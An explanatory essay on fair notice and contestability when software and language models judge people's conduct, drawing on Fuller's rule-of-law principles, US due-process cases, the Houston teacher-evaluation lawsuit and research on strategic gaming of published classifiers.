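# Fair notice and contestability when AI systems judge human conduct

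## What it means for an AI system to judge conduct

Employers, public agencies and online platforms use software to check whether people have followed a rule. The software may compare two databases, score each person with a machine-learning model, or give a conversation to a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind chatbots) with instructions to look for violations. A flag is an output that marks someone's conduct as a suspected breach. The deployer is the organization that uses the system to judge people. A penalty is any serious loss the deployer imposes because of a flag, such as a dismissal, a stopped benefit, a debt or an account ban. Most of the debate about these systems concerns fair notice and contestability. Fair notice is the requirement that people could have known, before they acted, what the rule forbade. Contestability is the practical ability to show that a decision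 was wrong and have it reversed.

A driver who finds work through a ride-hailing app may discover one morning that the app has locked him out. TechRadar's *'A computer should not make decisions on its own'* reports that Uber was fined $1 billion in August 2026 under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, for using automated systems to suspend 171 drivers based on their behavior and customers' feedback. ABC7 Chicago's *More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints* (2026) reports that several drivers in Chicago who said Uber had wrongly removed them were reinstated after asking a television newsroom for help.

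A benefit claimant may find out about a flag on their case when the payments stop. About 23,000 families in the UK lost child benefit because government data wrongly showed that they had emigrated. Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not 'adequately consider' impact* reports that the National Audit Office, the public-spending watchdog, found that the tax authority was short of experienced staff and had dropped a check against payroll records, which might have shown that a parent was still working in the country. It makes little difference to the parent that a data match like this needs no machine learning.

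In a hypothetical case, a crime novelist asks a chatbot how long a certain poison takes to act and whether a coroner would find it. Another model, running in the background, checks the exchange against a policy on "facilitating violence", and the company closes her account by evening.

### Judging, predicting and ranking

Judging conduct means asking whether something a person has already done broke a rule. Much of the literature on automated decisions instead concerns predicting what a person will do. *The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, and the Future of Criminal Justice* (2026) contrasts an archive, which stores what happened, with a predictive system, which turns past conduct into claims about what someone is likely to do next. Ranking, a third task, orders applicants for something scarce, such as a job or a college place, and the applicant at the bottom need not have done anything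 wrong.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) strictly defines the predictive category as systems that use machine learning, predict future outcomes, and make decisions about individuals based on those predictions. COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again or fail to appear in court, meets all three conditions. Indiana's automated welfare-eligibility system made decisions about individuals, but it falls outside the category because it applied hand-written rules and predicted nothing. College admissions can fall inside or outside, depending on whether a college selects applicants by their predicted first-year grades or applies a rule, such as admitting everyone above a fixed test score.

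Judging people requires rules they can know beforehand, because accusing someone of breaking a rule presupposes that the rule existed at the time, and blaming them presupposes that they could have found it out. A forecast presupposes neither. Wang and colleagues imagine a state, West Dakota, that scraps its minimum driving age and licenses teenagers by their estimated accident risk. Families there cannot plan for when a child will qualify, which is a real drawback, but the state is not accusing any teenager of anything. Forecasts that lead to punishment are different. Retributivists, who tie punishment to past wrongdoing, object to them. As *Forks Over Knives* (2020) summarizes their view, a person must have done something prohibited, and not merely be "at risk" of it, before losing the right to determine their own future.

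The boundary between judging past conduct and predicting future conduct is not sharp. In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) compare a policing algorithm that works from historical crime data with one that scans camera footage after a reported crime. They conclude that the division into predictive and diagnostic tools is too crude to settle which is fair, and that it matters more whether the evidence would still be informative in a society without the injustices that shaped it. Their point also applies to fraud detection, where a model can assess whether a claimant lied by using statistics about people who resemble the claimant. The result has the form of a judgment about the claimant's conduct but is based on the conduct of others.

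Choosing whom to check is another borderline case. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the government's answer of 22 October 2026 that the Department for Work and Pensions uses no AI or machine-learning model "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Four weeks later, International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model that picks which claims to Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit, to review, with staff making all the decisions. Both statements can be true. Selecting a claim for review is not a finding that the claimant broke a rule, provided that the reviewer looks at the claim and does not treat its selection as evidence.

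Berman's *A Government of Laws and Not of Machines* gives a reason for treating the two tasks differently, though its subject is policing and national security. She thinks officials should welcome machine predictions where they have wide discretion and mistakes do little harm. But she argues that prediction threatens the rule of law where legal rules tightly constrain the decision and a false positive (a flag on someone who did not break the rule) does serious harm. She considers a model that is right ninety-nine times in a hundred, so better accuracy alone would not resolve her concern.

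### From written policy to penalty

In *Policy-as-Prompt*, a study by Spotify staff of content moderation, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) divide the work of applying a written policy into operationalization, which turns the policy into guidelines, training data and thresholds, and enforcement, which applies them to cases. In the older approach, people label examples under the guidelines and a model learns from the labels. In the newer one, the deployer puts the policy directly into a prompt, the written instructions an LLM receives along with the material it must assess.

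The novelist's case might run like this:

1. The company publishes a policy against facilitating violence.
2. Its staff write a prompt, which may be longer and more specific than the public text.
3. The model processes the prompt and the conversation and returns a score, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. The company has set its threshold at 0.80, so the score produces a flag.
5. A further setting attaches a penalty to the flag, perhaps a warning for a single flag and closure for several, or closure at once.
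6. Review comes before the penalty, or only if she appeals, or never. Human review in the full sense means that a person with the information, time and authority to reject the flag examines it.

The system flags conduct *x* whenever *s*(*x*; *m*, *p*) ≥ *t*, where *s* is the score, *m* the model, *p* the prompt and *t* the threshold. The written policy affects the score through the prompt or through the examples used to train the model. The model, prompt and threshold together make up the operative rule, the standard that the system actually applies. If the threshold had been 0.85, the novelist would have kept her account under the same published policy.

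The punctuation of a prompt can also affect an AI system's verdicts. Palla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sort 2,115 playlist requests into policy categories, using requests that moderators at a music platform had helped to label. The prompts expressed the same policy in different styles. Prompts with sections and bullet points gave the most accurate results, and wordy prompts the least accurate. A version with altered punctuation and a concise version had practically the same average accuracy, 78.90 and 78.97 percent, yet they gave different verdicts on some requests, an effect known as predictive multiplicity. A deployer who watches only the average would see almost no change, even though some users would get a different verdict.

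That model dates from 2024 and was tested with research prompts, so the size of the effect may differ in current systems. Later papers still raise the same concern. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that a policy in a prompt is not stable enough on its own to deliver the enforcement it promises, and *Case as Judge* (2026), citing earlier experiments, warns that minor changes in wording or presentation can alter decisions on unchanged content.

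Older software also departs from policy. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* explains that programmers make mistakes when translating policy into code, and use their own judgment where the policy is vague. Its most serious example is the British Post Office, whose flawed software led to the conviction of hundreds of postmasters for theft or fraud over some twenty years. *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law* (Smuha, 2024) describes an error in Idaho, where a statistical formula set the support budgets of disabled adults. An entry for "other neurological impairment(s)" reduced a person's budget by $8,095, and a high need for help with feeding reduced it by $5,715. The formula allocated money and accused nobody, but it shows that software can apply a rule officials would be unlikely to choose, in this case that greater need should bring less support.

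### Fuller's eight requirements

The standard list of what a rule needs to govern people comes from *The Morality of Law* (1964), by the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. Fuller tells of a King Rex who tries to be a great lawgiver and keeps failing, and he derives eight requirements from these failures. Each requirement has a counterpart in automated enforcement. The breaches in the table are invented examples.

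| Requirement | What it asks | A breach by an automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Rules address kinds of conduct, not particular individuals | A prompt singles out one driver who has organized a strike |
| Publicity | People can find the rule | A platform's list of banned topics exists only in its prompt |
| Prospectivity | The rule applies to later acts only | A new model rescans old chats and flags messages that were allowed when users sent them |
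| Clarity | People can understand the rule | The terms forbid "misuse" and leave the model to supply the meaning |
| Consistency | Rules do not contradict each other | An app penalizes late arrival and also the speed that punctuality would require |
| Possibility of compliance | People are able to obey | A benefits system demands a document that only a defunct employer could issue |
| Stability | The rule does not change too quickly | The deployer rewrites the prompt every week |
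| Congruence | Enforcement follows the declared rule | The terms permit crime fiction, and the system flags the novelist anyway |

Fuller thought the list had moral weight because following it means treating people as agents who can understand rules and answer for their faults. If nobody credits them with that capacity, he wrote, "we no longer judge a man, we act upon him". A risk score with a penalty attached comes close to this. The British philosopher H.L.A. Hart disagreed with Fuller. As *Declaring Law* (Harmon, 2025) explains, Hart saw the eight requirements as rules of efficiency, and thought rules for effective poisoning could satisfy them just as well. His objection doesn't undermine the list as an account of what people need in order to follow a rule, but it does mean that a system could meet all eight requirements while enforcing a harsh or unjust policy.

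Fuller's account of law may also not fit every case. He wrote about general rules that a government enacts, which he distinguished from "managerial direction", the detailed instructions a superior gives in pursuit of a goal. An app's instruction to a driver to take a particular street is managerial direction. But a company that publishes terms of service and shuts people out for breaking them has adopted the form of general rules, so the comparison with law seems fair.

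None of Fuller's eight principles gives the accused person a chance to speak. Waldron, in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, complains that legal philosophers neglect procedure, and he sets a separate list of procedural rights beside Fuller's. It includes a hearing before an impartial tribunal, time to prepare, the right to present evidence and confront witnesses, reasons that respond to the arguments made, and some right of appeal. He finds that only congruence, among Fuller's eight, comes close to being procedural. A system can satisfy one list and fail the other. The novelist might receive individual notice (word that the system has flagged her, for what, and how to respond), a full explanation and a patient hearing, and still lose under a rule that no user had ever seen. The parent might live under a clear published rule and never get the chance to say that the family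 had not moved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) notes that the two lists are connected, because it is difficult to make a case at a hearing if the governing rules are secret, indeterminate or constantly changing.

### Aligned deployment

In AI research, alignment often means that a system does what its developer or user intends. The person being judged is usually neither the developer nor the user. For that person's sake, aligned deployment also requires the rule the system applies to match the rule the deployer declared to the people being judged. This is Fuller's principle of congruence, applied to software instead of officials.

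According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, laws guide citizens' conduct and direct how officials respond when citizens disobey. A secret law gives citizens no guidance but may still direct officials very well. Similarly, a prompt can steer a model exactly as the deployer wishes while users rely on a different text. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI should serve, mainly calls for AI systems not to erode predictable and uniformly applied rules, for instance by fabricating evidence. Aligned deployment also places a demand on the deployer, because a system that follows the deployer's instructions can depart from the rules users rely on.

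Indiana is the clearest example. In 2006 the state launched a plan to outsource and automate eligibility checks for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other programs. According to Smuha, the state invited bids for a process that would "reduce fraud, curtail spending, and move clients off the welfare rolls". Under the resulting rules, any slip in the application process, even a missed phone call from a caseworker, counted as an active refusal to cooperate and led to denial. Some of the wrongful denials came from technical failures. But denying someone over a missed call served the stated aim of moving clients off the rolls, even though it misread any rule about refusing to cooperate. More capable software with the same instructions could have made matters worse in Indiana, whereas a corrected formula would have solved Idaho's problem.

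The gap can also arise before anyone writes code. Under Dutch law, a parent whose childcare allowance was revised downward owed "the entire amount of the recovery". The tax authority interpreted this as all or nothing, so parents who had acted in good faith but could not prove the hours of care or their own contribution had to repay the whole year's allowance. Software that correctly implements such an interpretation will apply it in every case.

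### States and private firms

The law does not impose these duties on all deployers alike. Waldron's procedural list covers losses that a government imposes. For Europe, Pollicino (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rule of Law*, uses the components of the rule of law identified by the Venice Commission, an advisory body on constitutional law: officials must act within the law, people must be able to foresee how it applies, decisions must not be arbitrary, the law must treat everyone equally, and those it affects must be able to seek justice. European public authorities must also keep the harm their decisions do to individuals in proportion to the purpose. American government bodies often need a rational basis for their decision rules, partly because people cannot turn to a competing government instead. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* reports no matching obligation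 on private actors, who are often free to decide for poor reasons or for no reason.

Private firms still have duties under more specific laws. The GDPR binds companies as well as public bodies, and Uber was fined under it over suspensions on its platform. A data-protection regulator pursued that case, whereas the drivers in Chicago went to a television station.

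## Why people who are judged are owed notice and a hearing

The case for telling people about a flag and letting them answer it rests on five premises:

1. Deployers penalize conduct in order to guide it.
2. A rule can guide only people who are able to know it before they act.
3. Every method of detecting breaches makes errors, so some of the people it flags will have broken no rule.
4. The flagged person often holds the evidence that would expose the error.
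5. Whoever imposes a serious loss should bear the cost of checking that the person deserves it.

Premises 1 and 2 lead to fair notice. Premises 3, 4 and 5 lead to individual notice and a hearing, meaning a chance to answer the accusation before someone who can reject it.

Premise 1 has exceptions. A platform that closes a spammer's account mostly wants the spam to stop and may not care whether the spammer learns anything. But most deployers also want the penalty to change how everyone else behaves, which works only if people can find out what it was for.

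An Indiana case described in *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece in The Contrarian, illustrates premise 4. Omega Young lost her benefits because she missed an appointment while she was in the hospital, and she won her appeal the day after she died. The record of the missed appointment was accurate, and better software could not have found the hospital stay in it.

Premise 5 is a moral claim, and people dispute it more than the other premises. The main argument for it is that the deployer chooses the detector and the threshold, and saves money or trouble by acting on flags. If the flagged people bear the consequences of mistakes, the deployer has little reason to make fewer of them.

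### Rare offenses and false accusations

Premise 3 matters more than it might seem, because most people obey most rules. Suppose that 1,000,000 people claim a benefit and 5,000 of them (0.5 percent) break a rule. A detector that flags 90 percent of the rule-breakers and 1 percent of everyone else would flag 4,500 rule-breakers and 9,950 innocent people. About 69 percent of its flags would be wrong, even though it would classify almost 99 percent of people correctly.

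The share of flags that are right is *qb* / (*qb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *b* is the proportion of people who break the rule, *q* is the sensitivity and *f* is the false positive rate. If 10 percent of the claimants had broken the rule, 91 percent of the same detector's flags would be right. If only 0.5 percent had broken it, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.024 percent, or one in 4,200 innocent people, for 95 percent of the flags to be right.

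The detector is still useful for choosing whom to investigate. An official who checks flagged claims will find an offender about 31 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for claims picked at random. But the flag alone is a bad basis for stopping payments. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an automated system run by Michigan's labor department accused nearly 40,000 applicants for unemployment benefits of fraud, with an error rate of 93 percent.

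### Two Supreme Court cases

The US Constitution forbids government to take someone's property without "due process of law", and judges have had to decide what that requires when an agency stops a benefit. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which twenty New York City residents sued over their welfare payments. Under the city's procedure, a caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility first discussed those doubts with the recipient. If a supervisor agreed that the payments should stop, the supervisor sent the recipient a letter giving the reasons. The recipient then had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file, and could add a written statement. The recipient could have a hearing in person only after the payments had stopped.

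The Court had no complaint about the letter. It objected that recipients could not speak to the official who made the decision or question the witnesses against them. Most recipients lacked the education to argue well in writing. Nor could they rely on the caseworker to put their side, because the caseworker had usually gathered the facts against them. (A similar problem arises today if a reviewer reads only a case summary written by the software that raised the flag.)

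The Court required a hearing before the payments stop, because a recipient whom the state wrongly cuts off loses "the very means by which to live while he waits" and has to look for food and rent money instead of fighting the decision. The recipient must get detailed reasons in advance and be allowed to give evidence orally, confront witnesses and bring a lawyer. The person deciding must be impartial, have had no part in the original decision, and give reasons based only on the rules and the evidence at the hearing. The Court accepted that this would cost money, and that the state would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime. Justice Black dissented, objecting that the ruling left the government "helpless" to stop paying money it did not owe.

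Six years later Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, set out a more general test. Courts should weigh three factors:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and the probable value of further safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Roughly, a further safeguard is due when Δ*r* × *V* > *C*, where Δ*r* is how much the safeguard reduces the chance of wrongly imposing a loss, *V* is the size of that loss, and *C* is the safeguard's cost per case. This is a simplification, since Powell gave no formula and said that such cases involve more than weighing budgets against claimants' interests.

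Eldridge, a disabled worker, lost his case. Powell reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need, and that doctors' reports can be judged well enough on paper. The agency could therefore stop the payments first and hold the full hearing later, even though a final decision took more than a year. But Eldridge had received a tentative decision with reasons and had replied to it before the payments ended. Powell treated notice of the case against a person and a chance to answer it as the essence of due process. Vaughan's *Ford v. Shalala* describes a 1999 ruling that letters about changes to a federal income benefit were unconstitutional because they did not adequately explain the basis for the decision.

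European courts have reached similar conclusions from different laws. In eKasa, a case about software for detecting tax fraud, Slovakia's Constitutional Court held that people must know that an automated assessment exists, what it covers and how it affects them, because otherwise they cannot defend themselves against its errors (Verfassungsblog, *Preserving Procedural Fairness in The AI Era*, 2023).

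### The test applied to an automated cut-off

Suppose the agency in the worked example stops paying every claimant who is flagged. The claimants are poor and use the benefit to buy food, so the private interest is as strong as in *Goldberg*. The risk of error is high, since 69 percent of the cut-offs would be wrong.

The agency could add a safeguard by sending a letter that gives the reason, followed by a phone call with an official before the money stops. If this costs $200 per flag and delays each justified cut-off by a month, and the benefit is $800 a month, the agency spends $2.89 million on letters and calls and $3.6 million on payments to offenders. If it also catches 80 percent of the false positives, it prevents 7,960 wrongful cut-offs at about $815 each, roughly a month's benefit. Someone in Eldridge's position would have gone without payments for over a year, so the safeguard easily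 passes the test.

Agencies often could not do this calculation because they have never measured their error rates. Ho and colleagues argue that *Mathews* implicitly requires them to, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the software or a human official poses the greater risk of a wrongful loss. They think that adopting an untested AI system probably violates due process. *Adaptable Due Process* notes that since 1970, work requirements have forced many recipients to choose between attending a hearing and keeping a job, and cuts to legal services have made it unlikely that a lawyer will go with them. Few people may now be able to use the kind of hearing that the Court considered adequate in 1970.

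### How software changes the costs

Daniel Steinbock wrote about due process and data matching in 2005. Three years later, Citron's *Technological Due Process* was the first full application of these cases to government software. Citron argued that automation was undermining both notice and hearings. Systems in California and Texas had ended people's benefits without warning. Those in Colorado and Texas kept no audit trail (a record of the facts and rules behind each step), so their letters could give little explanation of why a claim had failed. After its launch in 2004, Colorado's system issued hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions and calculations, many because programmers had mistranslated the rules. The state's error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9 percent before the launch to 7.4 percent in 2005.

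A hearing might not have helped, because Citron warned that the officials who hold hearings can have automation bias, the tendency to assume that a computer is right. Trusting the software too much does not legally disqualify an official from hearing a case, as having a personal stake in it does. Citron proposed warning officials about the bias and making them explain in detail how far they relied on the computer's result.

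Her most original point is that courts applying *Mathews* should count every future case that a software fault would affect. Proving that a program is faulty may take an expert witness, and a court comparing the expert's fee with one person's benefits will probably refuse to require one. That comparison made sense for older procedures. When the Supreme Court declined to give suspended schoolchildren full hearings, it reasoned that schools would have to pay for a hearing at every future suspension. A software fault needs to be found only once, so courts should compare the fee with *N* × Δ*r* × *V*, where *N* is the number of those future cases. If an expert charges $100,000 and finds an error that would have taken benefits from 5,000 people, the fee comes to $20 a person.

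This works for faults that many cases share, but it would not have helped Young, whose hospital stay was a fact about her alone. It may also work less well for language models than for the hand-written code Citron had in mind. Prompt experiments by Palla and colleagues suggest that rewording an instruction to fix one kind of error can change verdicts in other cases, so each fix needs new testing.

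Citron later came to think due process was too narrow a frame. Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, observe that agencies hold great power because they respond expertly and quickly to changing conditions. An agency that hands its decisions to software nobody can explain weakens its claim to that power, and better hearings will not restore that claim.

### Accuracy, dignity and acceptance

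The argument so far has been that notice and hearings reduce errors. The dignity argument builds on Fuller's idea that people can answer for their faults, and holds that someone accused of wrongdoing should get to deny, explain or admit it. The Court in *Goldberg* mentioned a national commitment to "dignity and well-being", but mainly to explain why welfare matters. Its case for the hearing depended more on recipients' need and the risk of mistakes.

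If a detector never erred, there would be no instrumental case for a hearing. On the dignity view, the novelist with the closed account should still learn what she did and have a chance to respond, perhaps to ask for leniency. That seems right, though dignity alone probably would not justify months of delay or great expense. Nor does the dignity view support a hearing that cannot change the outcome, because an official who listens kindly but has no power to reject the flag is only pretending to take the person's answer seriously.

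The psychologist Tom Tyler's research on procedural justice also supports notice and a hearing. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) summarizes his finding that people are more willing to accept decisions, even unfavorable ones, when authorities give intelligible explanations that signal neutrality and respect and let people have their say. People also obey because they regard the authorities and their procedures as proper, not only because they like the results. This gives deployers who want cooperation a reason to offer explanations and a hearing. But Tyler's findings concern acceptance, and a company could probably gain a good deal of acceptance by sending courteous letters without lowering its false positive rate.

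### Objections

The objection that a private company can choose its customers is convincing for small firms and small losses, but much less so when people have nowhere else to go. Constitutional due process binds governments, and a café that stops serving someone owes him no hearing. The five premises, however, concern serious losses, whoever imposes them. The café's former customer can go next door, while a driver shut out of the main app in his city may lose most of his income. Abiri adds that people experience the largest platforms' rules about speech and visibility much like law. Fair procedures can make that power less arbitrary, but Abiri cites Rory Van Loo's argument that they cannot supply the consent of the governed.

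A company could try to avoid owing notice and a hearing by rewriting its terms to let it close any account for any reason. It would then accuse nobody of breaking a rule, so premises 1 and 2 would no longer apply. Premise 5 would still apply, because the driver would lose the same income. The company also wants other drivers to learn from a penalty what to avoid, and they can't if it gives no reason.

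Publishing rules is useful even if almost nobody reads terms of service, because fair notice requires only that people could have known the rule. Rules also reach many people who never open the document. Fuller observed that people often follow the law by copying others who know it better, and a drivers' association can read a policy once and explain it to thousands of members. Anyone answering a flag also needs the text to argue that their conduct fell outside it. Still, forty pages of terms are a poor way to inform anybody. New York used a letter and a conversation with a caseworker, a combination the U.S. Supreme Court thought was probably the most effective.

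A sufficiently accurate system may not need hearings. If the false positive rate in the worked example fell to 0.024 percent, about 237 innocent people would still lose their benefits, but the letters and phone calls would cost about $24,000, or thirty months' benefit, for each wrongful cut-off they prevented. Under *Mathews*, that cost is a real argument for something cheaper, such as a clear letter and quick correction afterwards with back pay.

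It is hard to know that the rate is so low, because false positives come to light largely when the people flagged protest. Citron notes that officials may well study the algorithm if a terrorist gets past the No Fly list, but probably won't if it flags a four-year-old. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) recommends checking a random sample of results, which can uncover some of the errors that nobody protests. But an auditor working from the same file as the software would still have missed Young's hospital stay. More capable models will make fewer mistakes with the information they have, but somebody still has to ask the claimant for what the file leaves out.

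Cost is the most serious objection. Powell warned that money spent protecting the undeserving may "come out of the pockets of the deserving", since welfare budgets are limited. He also expected most people to demand a hearing if their payments continued until it took place. Martin and colleagues argue that imposing the same safeguards on every use of AI would hurt the claimants those safeguards are meant to protect. The share of American unemployment claims paid on time fell from 97 percent before the pandemic to below 60 percent when applications surged. If claimants could opt out of even a simple automated check for blank answers, agencies would have to run two systems, and everyone would wait longer.

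Instead, they propose matching the procedure to the risk. Software that turns a scanned form into text needs very little procedure. They place fraud detection near the other end of the scale and single it out as a use where human oversight is especially important. Their argument against blanket safeguards therefore does little to weaken the case for hearings before serious penalties.

Deployers also have some control over the cost of hearings, because it rises with the number of flags. In the worked example, a threshold high enough to halve the false positives would save nearly 5,000 phone calls but miss some offenders. Skipping the calls altogether would shift the cost of errors to 9,950 people who broke no rule and have little money to absorb it. Some penalties, such as hiding a comment for a day, are too small and too frequent for a hearing before each one. Premise 5 covers only serious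 losses, and for a hidden comment, prompt correction afterwards is probably enough.

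## Published rules and the fear of gaming

Besides its policy text, a deployer that wants to give fair notice can publish the features its system uses (the facts about a person that go into the score), the threshold, the model itself, or examples of past decisions. From the policy text, the crime novelist would learn that she must not facilitate violence. A list of features would add little, because a language model processes the whole conversation. The threshold of 0.80 would help her only if she could score a question before sending it, and for that she would need the model and the prompt. A few dozen anonymized verdicts on questions about poison, including some that the system let through, would probably help her most.

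How much a deployer needs to publish depends partly on how far its written policy differs from the rule its system actually applies, and outsiders often cannot see the difference. Tech Policy Press's *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* raises this problem at the US Social Security Administration, which is centralizing its claims processing. A tool's design can determine the outcomes of many cases without the public notice and comment that American administrative law requires.

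### The Houston teachers

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston Independent School District judged many of its teachers partly on how much their students' test scores had grown. The private company SAS calculated the figures with a program called EVAAS, which compared the average growth of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. The difference was divided by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, to give an index with five bands. Teachers with an index below −2 fell into the lowest band. An expert witness for the teachers saw no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99, although they belong to different bands.

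Officially, the score was one factor among several, but the operative rule seems to have been much closer to "stay above −2". In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract, and aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. It defined "ineffective" by the score, and evaluated principals on whether the district met the goal. The district fell well short, with 20 to 25 percent of these teachers leaving each year. The teachers also alleged that the district made supervisors match their classroom ratings to the scores, which the district denied.

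The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. SAS treated its code as a trade secret, so, as Education Week (2017) reported, even the district could not see how the company calculated the scores. The district did not check them either. It gave teachers a general description of the method and a list of the students linked to them, and conceded that no one could recalculate a score from these. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code and still could not recalculate the scores. If a teacher found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it, because that meant paying to rerun the analysis for every teacher, which could change everyone else's score.

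In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to throw out the claim that this violated procedural due process. It relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over traces of cocaine in urine samples that were no longer available for a second test. The judge held that a general account of EVAAS was not enough for the teachers, just as an account of the laboratory's general methods had not been enough for the controllers. He also gave little weight to the "one factor" defense, writing that it "beggars belief" that a hearing officer could freely disregard the score.

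The teachers lost their other main arguments. The judge thought that using a blunt tool could still be rational, and that the rule was not too vague, since teachers knew they could lose their jobs over a low score.

The ruling allowed the due process claim to go forward without finally deciding it, and in October 2017 the district settled. It agreed to stop using EVAAS and to pay $237,000 in legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). No court therefore decided how much SAS would have had to reveal, or whether showing the code to an independent expert under a confidentiality agreement would have been enough. The judge's remedy for a secret algorithm that violates due process was to drop the policy, "while leaving the trade secrets intact". The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended such dismissals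 in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

The decision is also more about contestability than fair notice. With the code and all the data, a teacher could have checked her score in June, but she still would not have known the previous September how to teach differently. The score depended on her students' future results and those of other students across the state.

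### Why deployers fear disclosure

SAS kept its code secret to protect its business. Agencies and companies also often defend secrecy by saying that people who know how a detector works will find ways around it.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this worry as a two-player game. Jury publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their features. Contestant sees the rule and can change their features from *x* to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a Contestant who would be rejected gains 2 by becoming acceptable, and does so whenever some acceptable *y* costs less than 2 to reach. The paper's example is the number of books in a child's home, which predicts success at school. If a school used it to choose students, parents could buy an attic full of books that nobody reads, and the number would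 no longer predict success.

Systems that detect misconduct may be more exposed to gaming than school admissions, because the people they look for already have something to hide. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, doubt that gaming is as common as deployers suggest, but they accept that software can make it worse. One program may replace hundreds of officials, so a trick that beats it works wherever the program is used. A judge may notice that people have started wearing suits only to make a good impression and discount the suits, but an unmodified program returns the same result for the same inputs. Gaming can also hurt honest people, because an agency that loses a useful signal has to either miss more fraud or investigate more innocent people.

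A deployer can publish its rule and offset gaming by raising the cut-off. In an example from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), people truly qualify at a score of 50. Publishing a cut-off of 52 restores perfect accuracy, because everyone who qualifies can raise their score to 52 and nobody else can. But someone who starts at 51 now has to work to get a result they already deserved.

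### Two features, two effects

Suppose a benefits agency forbids claimants from hiding earnings. Of its 1,000 claimants, 100 hide earnings anyway, and each gains $600 a year. Being flagged costs a claimant $1,000. The agency is choosing between two detectors.

One feature flags anyone who declares less than the wages their employer reported. Underdeclaring wages is part of the misconduct. If the agency publishes the feature, an offender can avoid a $1,000 loss by giving up $600, so they declare the wages.

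The second rule flags anyone who has changed bank accounts twice in a year, because past offenders often did so. While the rule is secret, it catches 60 offenders and 45 honest claimants. Once it is public, offenders keep the same account, at a cost of perhaps $20 in inconvenience, and go on hiding their wages. Forty of the honest claimants also put off changing accounts. The other five cannot, perhaps because they are leaving a violent partner and need to get out of a joint account.

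| | Wage gap, secret | Wage gap, published | Bank changes, secret | Bank changes, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants hiding earnings | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Offenders flagged | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 0 | 0 | 45 | 5 |

Publishing the first feature ends the misconduct. Publishing the second leaves the misconduct untouched and makes every remaining flag a false positive.

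A person changes a feature when *G* > *c*, where *G* is the loss they avoid and *c* is the cost of the change. Here *c* is $600 for the wage gap and $20 for the bank account. If being flagged cost only $500, offenders would still change the bank account to evade detection but would no longer comply with the rule to close the wage gap, so publication improves conduct only when the expected penalty exceeds the profit from breaking the rule. Flagging only claimants who have both features can also backfire, because an offender could escape for $20 by changing the bank account.

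The wage gap can be evaded, because an offender could ask the employer to pay in cash. Cofone and Strandburg explain such problems by distinguishing three layers of proxies (stand-ins for something the deployer can't observe directly). The recorded data stand in for a person's real features. The features stand in for an outcome the model estimates, such as the chance that a prisoner will be arrested again. That outcome stands in for what the deployer cares about, such as violent crime. People who are judged cannot change the deployer's choice of outcome, so Cofone and Strandburg think deployers should generally disclose it. The people judged also rarely control what the databases record, although cash wages are an exception. That usually leaves only the features to game, and many of those are hard to change.

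They add that people will struggle to exploit models because models combine features in complicated ways. This argument is less persuasive now than it was in 2019, because a claimant can ask a chatbot to work through a published formula.

Hardt and colleagues' model also counts some good results as failures. It measures a classifier's accuracy against the features people had before they responded to the rule, so a claimant who starts declaring wages after reading the rule counts as an offender the detector missed. This makes sense when people buy books that go unread, since those do nothing for a child's schooling, but much less sense when the rule is meant to change what people do. Cofone and Strandburg reserve the term "socially undesirable gaming" for responses that make a proxy less informative about the deployer's real goal.

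They also warn that deployers have their own interests. A deployer can respond to gaming by finding features more closely tied to the misconduct, or it can keep a loose proxy that is easy to measure and say that disclosure would ruin it. Secrecy is usually less work for the deployer, but much of the resulting burden falls on the people it wrongly flags.

### How well secrecy works

Hardt and colleagues thought secrecy might sometimes be necessary for good performance but was not a robust solution, because information leaks and outsiders can often learn how a classifier works from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models people who have to estimate an unpublished classifier from whatever data they can find. A fraud ring that files hundreds of claims will have far more data than a parent who files one, so secrecy may hide the rules from honest people more effectively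 than from fraudsters.

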